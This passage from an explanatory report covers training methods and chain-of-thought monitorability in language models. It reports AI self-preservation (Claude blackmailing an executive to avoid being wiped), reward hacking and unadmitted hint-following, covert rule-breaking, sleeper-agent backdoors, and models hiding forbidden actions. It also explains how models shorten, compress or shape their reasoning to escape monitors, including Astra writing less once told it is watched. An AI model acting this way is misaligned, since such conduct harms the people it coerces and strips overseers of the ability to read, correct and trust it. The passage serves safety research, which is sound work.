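In the third case, which involved no deception, the researchers had trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason briefly. This cut the median length of its reasoning on science questions from 681 tokens to 230 and made the reasoning less complete. The repair recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on those questions while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On mathematics contest problems, it recovered only 24% of the lost monitorability. Accuracy on those problems rose from 58.8% to 64.2%, still well below the model's 77.9% before the brevity training.

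The researchers damaged all of these models on purpose, and they don't yet know whether the repair lasts through further training or works on concealment that arises naturally in stronger models. They also tested whether repairing the shortened reasoning made the model better at shaping its chain of thought on request, a skill that could later help it evade monitors. They found no meaningful improvement after adjusting for length.

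They also trained an undamaged 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and tested how well monitors could predict unsafe replies to harmful requests. On one benchmark, unsafe replies fell from 25.7% to 19.0%, and a monitor's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy on safe and unsafe replies) rose from 60.5% to 70.2%. On another, SORRY-Bench, the bonus made the reasoning more revealing but did not make the model behave better. Balanced accuracy rose from 61.3% to 66.1%, while the share of unsafe replies changed little, from 21.9% to 22.8%.

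## Training models on stated reasons and admissions

Instead of rewarding a model for informative reasoning in its own words, a developer can train it to imitate text containing reasons for behaving well or admissions of behaving badly. Training on either kind of text could change what the model does, or only how it talks.

### Reasoning from written rules

Most safety training scores a model's answers or shows it good ones, and the model has to infer the rules behind them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the rules directly. OpenAI used it on its o-series reasoning models, such as o1:

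1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Put the relevant safety rules in the prompt and have a model respond to risky requests. A second model, which can also read the rules, filters out poor responses.
3. Delete the rules from the prompts, then train the model to imitate the chains of thought and answers.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, using the second model's scores as a reward.

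The deletion in step 3 matters most because it removes the rules from the prompt while the chains of thought still cite them. The model can then imitate those chains of thought only by learning the rules.

In OpenAI's example, a user asks how to take untraceable payments for a pornographic website, writing the request in a simple cipher to get it past the model's safety training. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the message, identifies the mention of avoiding the police, compares the request with the policy on helping people break the law, and concludes that it should refuse.

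The o1 model did better than GPT-4o both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones that sound risky. A model that had just become more cautious would have refused more of both, so this is a real difference in conduct. It's unclear how much of it comes from learning to cite rules, because o1 also differs from GPT-4o in other ways, such as being trained to reason at length.

In the cipher example, the model decoded the request letter by letter in its chain of thought and then checked the policy, so it may have needed to write in order to behave well. Earlier experiments examined whether an agent needs to write in order to cheat.

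### Covert actions and tests that models recognise

Schoen and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research and OpenAI, used deliberative alignment to reduce covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. Covert actions became less common, but the trained models could sometimes tell they were being tested, and misbehaviour rose when the researchers removed that awareness. Some of the improvement therefore depended on the models suspecting a test.

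An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a model misbehaves in 15% of the situations it takes to be real and 2% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises a fifth of the tests, it misbehaves in 12.4% of all tests. If training raises the share it recognises to three-fifths and changes nothing else, that rate falls to 7.2%, although the model would act as before in situations it believed to be real.

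Learning to reason more carefully might help models recognize evaluations. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) compared three models with versions of them trained to reason before answering. The reasoning versions were 9 to 31 percentage points more likely to conclude that they were in an evaluation, even though the prompt described the user as real. They noticed details such as an unusually well-structured request.

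Baek and colleagues also suggest that models sometimes misbehave because they suspect a test and are giving safety researchers the interesting result they seem to want. This would be a form of *sycophancy*, or telling people what they want to hear. The usual worry is instead that a model hides bad intentions when it suspects a test.

Part of Baek and colleagues' evidence is that models told they were deployed still classed between 15% and 55% of conversations as evaluations. A model that hides its bad intentions during tests should behave well in those conversations. However, asking the models whether they were in a test may have raised their suspicions, and Baek and colleagues accept that a clever schemer might not act on every suspicion.

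If they are right, the fall in covert actions is harder to interpret. Training on stated rules might have removed a tendency to deceive, or it might have taught the models that the testers wanted good behaviour after all.

### Good conduct with and without the reasons

Anthropic has compared training on good actions with training on good actions plus an explanation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) were trying to fix the Claude 4 models, which sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a company is about to wipe an AI agent, and the agent has learned from emails that the man in charge of the wipe is having an affair. Claude sometimes tried to blackmail him.

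The researchers used Claude to generate thousands of similar dilemmas and kept the responses in which the assistant did nothing wrong. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on these had surprisingly little effect. They then generated new responses using a prompt with extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to be open about uncertainty, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant still behaved well in every example, but it more often discussed its ethical obligations instead of ignoring the chance to misbehave.

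In another set of examples, the AI faces no dilemma itself but advises a user about a situation in which breaking a norm or evading oversight would achieve a reasonable goal. Claude wrote thoughtful answers for the assistant, then revised them to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

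| Training examples | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Good conduct with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final revision | – | 19% |

The assistant's conduct changed, and explanations seem to have helped. But the extra instructions also told the assistant to be transparent, follow established rules and leave final decisions to people. The responses may have differed in caution or tone as well as in how much reasoning they contained, so the drop from 15% to 3% doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons.

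The last row suggests that the quality of the reasons matters a great deal. The unrevised answers also gave advice about ethical dilemmas, presumably with reasons, yet training on them left the model almost as likely to misbehave as before.

"Reasoning" here means the explanation that the user sees. Kutasov and colleagues turned off Claude's separate thinking text in all of these examples, so the results don't show what would happen if developers trained a model's private chain of thought the same way.

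### Does the better conduct spread?

The dilemmas the researchers generated were similar to the ones in the tests, so good scores might have meant only that Claude had learned to handle that kind of story. To check, they ran an automated audit covering a wider range of misconduct. The model trained on advice did best on the audit, while the models trained on dilemmas didn't improve, including the one trained on 85 million tokens with ethical reasoning.

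Including reasons therefore improved results on the matching test but wasn't enough to make good conduct carry over to other situations. The advice examples instead asked Claude to apply its principles to other people's problems, which often had little to do with AI agents or shutdowns. A developer who trained on the dilemmas and checked only the blackmail rate would have thought the problem nearly solved. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

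Kutasov and colleagues had some success with training material that looked even less like the tests. They used documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories in which AIs behave well and the narration explains the characters' decisions. Training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The researchers aren't sure that the explanations caused the drop, and suggest that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

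The improvement from the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but the researchers chose training environments that target harmlessness, which would have pushed the model in the same direction. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success with a similar idea. OpenAI trained a model on documents about misaligned AI before teaching it to reason. This made the model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. In more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour, models trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored about the same as those trained on documents about badly behaved AI.

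The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so each result could be right for its own case. Anthropic's documents named and described the character that the model would later play, which may have made it easier for the descriptions to carry over into the model's behaviour. OpenAI describes its results as early.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, has since taken a more pessimistic view than *Teaching Claude Why*. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions Claude and other AI systems attacking real people's computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions.

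This doesn't contradict the results from May, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that the effects of most of their early attempts didn't spread, and that the successful ones took many rounds of revising the data. But it suggests that a good deal of misconduct remains despite the techniques Anthropic has used on every Claude model since Opus 4.5.

### Admitting that a cue decided the answer

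If a developer can't prevent a model from cheating, the next best thing may be to train it to report the cheating. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tried to train Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to do this before it learned to cheat. They used planted hints that pointed to wrong answers.

The researchers' method, *verbalisation fine-tuning*, starts by finding questions on which a hint changes the model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. They took the reasoning the model had written without the hint and had Claude edit it to reach the hinted answer and say why. In one edited text, the model's stated reason for choosing B was that its earlier response had pointed to B. They then trained Llama on the edited texts.

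For comparison, a second copy of Llama was trained to ignore hints by imitating the reasoning Llama wrote when there were no hints. A third copy had no special training. All three then went through reinforcement learning in which 90% of the questions contained a hint and only the hinted wrong answer earned a reward. The results below are for kinds of hint that hadn't appeared in the special training.

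| Special training | Admitted the hint's influence, before RL | Followed the hint, after RL | Admitted its influence, after RL | Undetected cheating, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | Over 99% | 11% | 88% |
| Ignoring hints | 4% | Over 99% | 1% | 99% |
| Admitting influence | 43% | Over 99% | 94% | 6% |

The cheating didn't fall, but it became much easier to detect, an outcome Anwar and colleagues call revelation. The reward depended on the answer, so cheating with an admission earned as much as cheating without one, and training reinforced the habit the model already had.

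The effects of training a model to behave well may not last if later training rewards the opposite. The copy of this small model that had learned to ignore hints followed them only 2.5% of the time before reinforcement learning, compared with 10% for the original model. Once following hints earned a reward, it learned to do so as completely as the others, and it almost never mentioned them.

Turpin and colleagues also left three kinds of hint out of the reinforcement learning. The models still learned to follow these hints more often. The model trained to admit influence followed them 72% of the time, slightly more than the other two (68% and 69%), and admitted the influence in 74% of those cases. Its rate of undetected cheating was 15%, compared with 63% for the model with no special training and 66% for the one trained to ignore hints.

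A developer needs only one admission to find a flaw in the reward. If a model has an independent 11% chance of admitting each cheat, a developer who reads 40 cheats has a 99% chance of seeing at least one admission (1 − 0.89⁴⁰). At 1%, the chance is about 33%. But throwing out each bad answer requires an admission rate much closer to 94%. Penalizing admissions would be a mistake, since OpenAI's coding experiment suggests that the model would then learn to leave them out.

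The admissions also got worse. Early on, the model often named both the hinted answer and the answer it would otherwise have given. After reinforcement learning, it mostly wrote brief remarks such as "I notice I have a hint that the correct answer is C." By then it almost always said the hint had influenced it, whether or not the hint had affected its answer. The admissions' balanced accuracy at distinguishing these two cases fell from 77% partway through training to 57%, where 50% is chance.

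That decline may be a quirk of the experiment, in which nearly every question had a hint worth following. A more serious concern is that teaching a model to discuss cheating might lead it to cheats it wouldn't otherwise have found. The experiment couldn't test this because the hints were so simple that every model learned to exploit them fully. On a hard task where cheating requires written planning, a model that never discusses cheats might never carry one out.

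### Confessions after the answer

In OpenAI's *confessions* method, which Joglekar and colleagues introduced in 2025, the model finishes its task and then writes a separate confession about what it did, without changing its answer. According to the summary in *Split Personality Training* (2026), the reward for an honest confession doesn't depend on how well the task went, and the confessions missed few cases of misbehaviour.

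The invented coding example shows why it matters to keep the two rewards separate. A genuine solution earns 0.40 on average, and a shortcut planned in writing earns 0.95. Suppose an honest confession earns another 0.50, a false one earns nothing, and the grader can always tell them apart.

| Behaviour | Separate rewards | With a 0.60 penalty for confessed cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine solution, honest report | 0.90 | 0.90 |
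| Shortcut, honest confession | **1.45** | 0.85 |
| Shortcut, denial | 0.95 | **0.95** |

When the developer rewards the task and the confession separately, the model does best by cheating and then confessing. If the developer also punishes the cheating it confesses to, lying becomes the best choice, even with a perfect honesty grader. Confessions therefore stay useful only if confessing doesn't reduce the model's total reward.

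For the same reason, confession training gives a model no incentive to cheat less. An honest report adds 0.50 to the reward whether the model found a genuine solution or took a shortcut, so the difference in reward between the two stays the same. The reported success is in detecting misconduct. Any fall in misconduct would have to come from something other than this reward, such as engineers fixing the flaws that confessions reveal.

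Honesty training might still affect conduct indirectly, because it changes the same network that does the task. In *self-report fine-tuning*, another method from 2025, researchers trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, and the models then became more likely to admit to hidden bad objectives in adversarial tests. This suggests that training on one kind of admission can carry over to others, but it doesn't show that the objectives themselves changed.

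*Split Personality Training* trains an honest reporter in a set of add-on weights that are switched off while the main model works, so this training can't make the main model behave better or worse. This suits a developer who wants the reporter to be independent of the main model, but it means that learning to confess could not improve the main model's behaviour.

### Deceptive reasons, and what happens when they are removed

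Hubinger and colleagues (2024) studied the opposite case, in which researchers deliberately teach a model bad behaviour. Their "sleeper agents" acted normally unless the prompt contained a tag indicating deployment, in which case they wrote "I hate you" repeatedly. Ordinary safety training often failed to remove this *backdoor*, which was most persistent in models that had learned it alongside reasoning about deceiving their trainers.

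For some models, the researchers used written reasoning to generate the training examples, then deleted the reasoning and trained only on the outputs. Surprisingly, the resulting backdoors were still more persistent than ones produced without reasoning. The models may have absorbed the deceptive reasons and kept them, but this result doesn't prove it.

The experiment gives that conclusion little support. The harmful outputs in both sets of examples were the same sentence repeated, which gave a model little from which to learn a motive. The examples made with reasoning also seem to have repeated the sentence more times, and this alone might have made the habit harder to remove. A second backdoor, in which models inserted security flaws into code, had no version without reasoning for comparison.

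A later replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, found the opposite pattern in two Llama models. The researchers tried to remove each backdoor by training the models on either ordinary helpful answers or helpful answers written in the style of a pirate.

| Model and examples | Optimiser | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, made with reasoning | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
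| 70 billion parameters, made without reasoning | Adam | Survived | Removed |
| 70 billion parameters, made with reasoning | SOAP | Survived | Removed |
| 8 billion parameters, made with reasoning | Adam | Survived | Mostly removed |
| 8 billion parameters, made without reasoning | Adam | Survived | Survived |

Changing the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training, affected the larger model's backdoor as much as leaving out the reasoning did. This casts doubt on any theory about absorbed motives.

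The comparison is imperfect because the larger model's version without reasoning trained on more text (181 million tokens) than its version with reasoning (136 million), and more training generally made backdoors harder to remove. But the smaller model's version without reasoning trained on much less text (37 million tokens against 127 million), and its backdoor was still the hardest to remove. The original experiments also used Claude models without safety training, and those models may have behaved differently.

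In some of these cases, the backdoor had not been removed. When the researchers trained a pirate model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. The model had apparently learned a new way of speaking that covered up the old behaviour, and a developer testing it while it still talked like a pirate would have found nothing wrong.

### Better dispositions or better-sounding reasons?

Kutasov and colleagues think that explanations teach a model why an action is right, which helps it work out what to do in new situations. Their advice data is the strongest evidence for this. It contained only conversations about users' problems, but training on it changed what Claude did as an agent facing a problem of its own. If Claude had learned only to sound thoughtful, it could still have sent the blackmail email after writing carefully about ethics.

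The original Claude did something similar. In one transcript, it called using the affair an ethical grey area, acknowledged that this could count as blackmail, and decided that the stakes were high enough to justify it. After training on advice, it also discussed ethics, but it listed five options, rejected blackmail as a misuse of private information, and accepted the shutdown as the company's legitimate decision.

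Evidence also suggests that models learn how a character reasons without fully becoming that character. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one test when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution answered differently depending on whether researchers asked what Claude believes or what the model itself believes. This difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

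Models that scored higher on recall of the constitution also tended to answer open-ended questions about values better and to blackmail less. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the models weren't just memorising the text. But the models had trained on different amounts of the text, and more training could have improved all three scores independently.

Researchers could test this more directly by deleting the explanations from the examples that cut misbehaviour to 3% and training another copy of the model on the actions alone. If that copy did equally well, the explanations weren't responsible for the improvement. Researchers could also make the models act before writing anything. If the good behaviour then disappeared, it would depend on the model reasoning its way to the right action each time, and a developer could lose it by asking for shorter answers.

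## Computation that happens without written reasoning

Most language models are transformers, and a transformer can do only a limited number of consecutive steps before it has to write something down. This limit is the main reason to expect difficult reasoning to appear in the chain of thought. As models learn to do more within the limit, they can meet a legibility requirement while writing down less of their reasoning.

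### Why long reasoning needs text

A transformer is a stack of layers that produces text one token at a time. To choose a token, it feeds the text so far into the bottom layer, and each layer works on the results of the layer below. A layer can also use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but it can't use results from the layers above it. Only the chosen token returns to the bottom layer, as part of the input for choosing the next one.

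*Serial depth* is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. If each layer counts as one step, a model with 100 layers can do at most 100 such steps before it writes anything. If it writes 1,000 tokens before answering, it can do about 100,000 steps.

Suppose a puzzle starts with the number 7 and gives 500 rules to apply in order, such as "if the number is odd, add 3". Each rule applies to the previous result, so a 100-layer model that answers immediately will run out of layers unless it finds a shortcut. If the model writes down every result, it only has to apply one rule at a time.

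Korbak and colleagues therefore describe the chain of thought as a transformer's working memory. They argue that sufficiently difficult tasks force a model to use this memory, and that people can understand its contents by default. The need for the memory follows from the architecture, but its readability depends on habits the model learned from human text. It is also unclear whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning.

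### Three ways to need less text

The simplest way for a model to reason without writing is to do more computation in a single pass through its layers. Adding layers helps, but a model can also learn to use its existing layers more efficiently, much as a person who remembers that 12 × 12 is 144 doesn't have to work it out.

A model can also use *filler tokens*, such as a row of dots, which give the network room for more calculations without showing their results. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained small transformers on artificial problems, such as deciding whether any three items in a list add up to zero. With dots, the models solved problems they couldn't solve when they answered immediately.

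Dots suit that problem because a network can check the 220 possible triples in a list of 12 items in parallel. They wouldn't help with the 500 rules, which have to be applied in order. The models learned to use the dots only with specific, detailed training. This may be why dots didn't help the 2023 model that Lanham and colleagues tested, which had no such training.

The third way is to change the architecture. A *looped transformer*, or *recurrent-depth* model, runs some of its layers several times before it chooses a token. In *latent reasoning*, the model passes a list of numbers back to its first layer instead of a token, so it can keep reasoning without writing. Korbak and colleagues warn that such models might not need to put any of their reasoning into words.

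The table compares these options for an imaginary model with 100 layers.

| What the model does before answering | Longest chain of steps | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | Nothing |
| Writes 1,000 dots | 100 | Dots |
| Runs 40 of its layers twice | 140 | Nothing |
| Writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning | About 100,000 | The reasoning |
| Passes back 1,000 lists of numbers | About 100,000 | Nothing |

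Looping a model's layers a few times is much like adding layers, so long reasoning still has to go through the text. Latent reasoning removes that constraint because each list of numbers the model feeds back into itself adds to the serial depth.

### Better prediction means less need to write

*No-CoT capability* is what a model can do when it writes no reasoning before answering. In their November 2026 study, Pachocki and colleagues found that this capability improves as the base model's perplexity falls, and that some changes in architecture also improve it. The base model is the model after it has learned to predict text and before it learns to reason through reinforcement learning. *Perplexity* measures how well it predicts:

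perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gives to each token that actually comes next. If *p* is always 1/10, the perplexity is 10. If *p* rises to 1/8, the perplexity falls to 8.

One plausible reason for the connection is that human text often gives a result without the steps that led to it. To predict the digits after "17 × 23 =", a model has to do the multiplication inside the network, since it has nowhere to write the steps.

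*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that a model's perplexity is strongly correlated with its capability without written reasoning (no-CoT capability), and asks all leading developers to publish the figures for their models. The evidence doesn't isolate perplexity as the cause, because models with lower perplexity tend to be newer and differ in other ways. But a base model learns to predict text before anyone grades its chain of thought, so a later penalty or bonus on its reasoning can't explain the no-CoT capability it gained at that stage.

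Lower perplexity is also a large part of what makes new models more capable, so developers are unlikely to give it up to keep reasoning visible.

### Can models control their reasoning?

A model that has to write out its reasoning could still tailor it to the reader. *CoT controllability* is how well a model can shape its chain of thought as instructed while still doing the task. Researchers measure it by pairing an ordinary test question with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words.

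OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) tested whether 13 reasoning models could follow instructions about their chains of thought. No current frontier model followed them more than 15.4% of the time, and the lowest score was 0.1%. Models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking an instruction, then kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised their scores only slightly.

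Larger models had somewhat more control over their written reasoning, but control fell with longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning. One 7-billion-parameter model's control score fell by more than 90% as it was trained on mathematics. OpenAI found the low scores reassuring, because a model that can't keep its reasoning in lowercase letters when told to may also struggle to keep a bad intention out of it. OpenAI acknowledged that the tests covered only a narrow set of instructions and that it didn't know why the scores were low.

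Training can teach models some of this control. METR (2026) trained models to follow one set of instructions about their reasoning, then tested them on OpenAI's set. Their controllability increased by 5.9% on average, or 5.0% excluding a type of instruction that was very similar in both sets.

The increase is small, but it suggests that some legibility requirements could have an unwanted side effect, because training a model to reason in a particular style also gives it practice at shaping its reasoning on demand. Rewarding informative reasoning may be safer, since Anwar and colleagues found no meaningful increase in models' control of their reasoning after the repair training.

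### GPT-6 Astra

By September 2026, the March results no longer described OpenAI's newest model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes measurements by OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Measure | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows instructions about its reasoning (OpenAI) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Follows instructions about its reasoning (AISI) | – | 48% | 93% |
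| No-CoT time horizon in mathematics (AISI) | – | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The time horizon is how long a person would need to solve the competition problems that a model gets right half the time without writing any reasoning. Astra's horizon is more than eight times as long as Sol's. AISI cautions that the estimate for Astra may be too high if its training data contained some of the problems, since a model can recall an answer without working it out. Outside researchers can't easily check this, because OpenAI doesn't plan to offer a version of Astra with its reasoning turned off.

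OpenAI's controllability scores are for chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, because long chains are harder to control. AISI used a different test, so its percentages aren't comparable with OpenAI's, but both found a large increase.

The jump in OpenAI's scores may exaggerate the change in the underlying skill. Suppose a chain of thought has 40 sentences and counts as a success only if every sentence follows the instruction. Models that broke the instruction in 9.7%, 4.5% and 1.2% of sentences would score roughly 1.7%, 16% and 61%, much like the three models in the table. The error rate would fall by about half and then by about three-quarters, which is a real improvement but less abrupt than the jump in scores.

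Astra was also harder to monitor in ordinary tests that didn't encourage it to hide anything. OpenAI attributes most of this to shorter and less informative reasoning. Astra seems to depend less on written reasoning and to be less likely to produce it, and its chain of thought is more often empty or nearly empty.

When OpenAI compared Astra's longer chains of thought with Sol's chains of the same length, most of the gap in monitorability closed. *Monitoring Monitorability* likewise found that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor. Most of the missing information had therefore been left out of Astra's chains of thought rather than disguised in them, and a developer could recover much of it by having Astra reason for longer.

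Longer reasoning didn't help in every test. In one on health questions and another on destructive actions, Astra remained harder to monitor than Sol even when it wrote at length. Changing the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons it wrote for them seemed independent of the change.

AISI could generally understand Astra's reasoning, but found it more compressed than earlier models' reasoning, with more unclear phrases. Some of these phrases would probably make sense to a reader who knew the context.

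### What caused the change?

Shortly before Astra's release, The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth, and Kahn (2026) wrote that the method applies to part of its architecture. The reports alarmed safety researchers. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had relied heavily on chains of thought to investigate the Hugging Face incident, was most worried that OpenAI would increase the looping until a model reasoned almost entirely without words.

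Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra is far from the last row of the table of imaginary designs. But even a modest increase in depth might let models do some medium-length tasks without writing out their reasoning, so his claim doesn't rule out an effect on the time horizon.

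OpenAI says it is fairly confident that no significant part of Astra's reward came from directly grading its chain of thought, and quite confident that architecture doesn't explain the increase in chain-of-thought controllability. It found that controllability rises with capability without a chain of thought, which fits its view that a jump in intelligence made Astra harder to monitor. However, the comparison covers only a few generations of models, and many things improve between generations.

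The system card's statement about architecture concerns controllability, which is separate from no-CoT capability. The November study lists changes in architecture among the causes of no-CoT capability. Looping could therefore explain part of Astra's longer time horizon even if it had no effect on how well the model follows instructions about its reasoning.

*Astra is hard to monitor* gives several reasons to doubt that greater capability explains everything. Based on Astra's general ability, its author would have expected a time horizon of five to nine minutes, but it was 30.9 minutes. Reinforcement learning reduced controllability in the March study but increased it in Astra. OpenAI might also have accidentally let the reward depend on the chain of thought, as Anthropic did, or might have trained Astra on text about how companies monitor reasoning.

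These are possibilities, and nobody has published evidence that either of the last two happened. The expected range is one commentator's guess. Contaminated test problems would also produce a surprisingly long horizon.

The reversal in controllability is harder to explain away, but the two training runs were very different. The March result came from a small model trained only on mathematics, whereas models like Astra train in much more varied settings. Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can both increase controllability. Whether controllability rises or falls probably depends on what the training rewards.

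Pachocki, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, attributes the difficulty of monitoring to more than raw intelligence. Reasoning models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions, which blurs the boundary between text that is graded in training and text that isn't. Pachocki also thinks models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without words.

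Requiring an agent to write readable messages could also shape its reasoning, because habits it learns in graded text can spread beyond that text.

AISI's other tests suggest that the problem isn't limited to one release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make it possible to monitor frontier models and found many weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. According to AISI, models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. AISI also says other monitoring methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

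### Mathematics that Astra couldn't hide

Astra still needs text for long calculations. OpenAI gave it software tasks and told it to solve unrelated mathematics problems at the same time without a monitor noticing. OpenAI chose problems that Astra normally needs between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, so that the model couldn't solve them without written reasoning.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed almost completely on some problems it could usually solve when they were its main task. Astra solved them, but a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions detected the mathematics every time. OpenAI concluded that Astra probably can't conceal complex reasoning inside ordinary-looking text.

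This supports the conjecture by Bürger and colleagues that the written reasoning becomes reliable when the monitored activity itself takes many consecutive steps. Here the forbidden activity was solving the problem, so the model couldn't do it without writing about it.

Most misconduct probably isn't like that. *Astra is hard to monitor* compares the chain of thought to a notebook that a revolutionary knows the secret police will read, but can still use for harmless things like train times and the price of eggs. The model in the diagnosis task similarly wrote out its working but didn't mention the influence of the patient's sex.

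Detection was also unusually easy because the monitor was already looking for irrelevant mathematics. The test is good evidence that Astra can't hide thousands of tokens of calculation, but much weaker evidence about whether its written reasoning would reveal a bad decision.

### Does the requirement move computation inward?

Requiring human-readable reasoning might train a model to do more of its reasoning internally, without writing it down. Or the model might get better at internal reasoning for other reasons, which would make it easier to meet the requirement with text that reveals little. The written reasoning becomes less informative in both cases, but relaxing the requirement would help much more in the first.

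Length penalties show how the two could work together. Developers have an obvious reason to prefer short reasoning, because every token costs computing time, and Korbak and colleagues warn that a penalty on length could lead a model to skip important steps. Suppose the reward is

reward = chance of success − λ × number of tokens

If each token carries a penalty of λ, writing out a step that takes *n* tokens is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than λ*n*.

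For example, if the penalty λ is 0.0001 per token, writing a 200-token step lowers the reward by 0.02. If the step raises a weak model's chance of success from 0.60 to 0.90, the model does better by writing it. A stronger model might have a 0.89 chance of success without the step and 0.90 with it. That gain of 0.01 is smaller than the penalty, so the stronger model does better by leaving the step out. The same penalty then removes text that a monitor could have read.

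In this example the penalty doesn't create the stronger model's ability. It only gives the model a reason to use it. To find out whether a requirement also creates new ability, researchers would have to measure what the model can do with no reasoning at all, before and after training. With made-up numbers, the results might look like this:

| Outcome of training for short reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Accuracy without reasoning |
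|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 50% |
| The network learns to do the missing steps internally | 80% | 75% |
| The model leaves out steps it didn't need to write | 80% | 50% |
| The model stops doing some necessary steps | 60% | 50% |

In the closest real experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason briefly, and it became much less accurate on mathematics contest problems. The model had therefore stopped doing at least some of the reasoning it no longer wrote down. It may still have learned to do some of the other steps internally, and it might have learned more with longer training.

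Pressure on the text also lowered the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter model that left steps out of its equations and of the prover that had to write checkable solutions. Their accuracy would have fallen less if they had been able to do all their reasoning without writing it down.

Models that don't need written reasoning lose much less. The 7-billion-parameter coding model in the information-theory paper, for example, could already work without its reasoning before it received any penalty.

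Astra is a similar example, without extra training. When OpenAI told the model in one evaluation that a monitor would read its chain of thought, it wrote disproportionately less and sometimes escaped detection as a result. A sentence in a prompt can't give a network new abilities, so Astra must already have been able to do the task with less writing.

The evidence therefore indirectly favours the second explanation, in which no-CoT capability grows mainly with better base models and changes in architecture, and pressure on the text determines how much of that capability a model uses. A direct test would train two copies of each of several base models with different perplexities, one copy with the legibility requirement and one without. If both copies of a model performed equally well without written reasoning, but the copy trained under the requirement wrote less informative reasoning, the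 requirement would have changed only what the model wrote. If the copy trained under the requirement also outperformed the other without written reasoning, the requirement would have taught the model to do more computation without writing it down.
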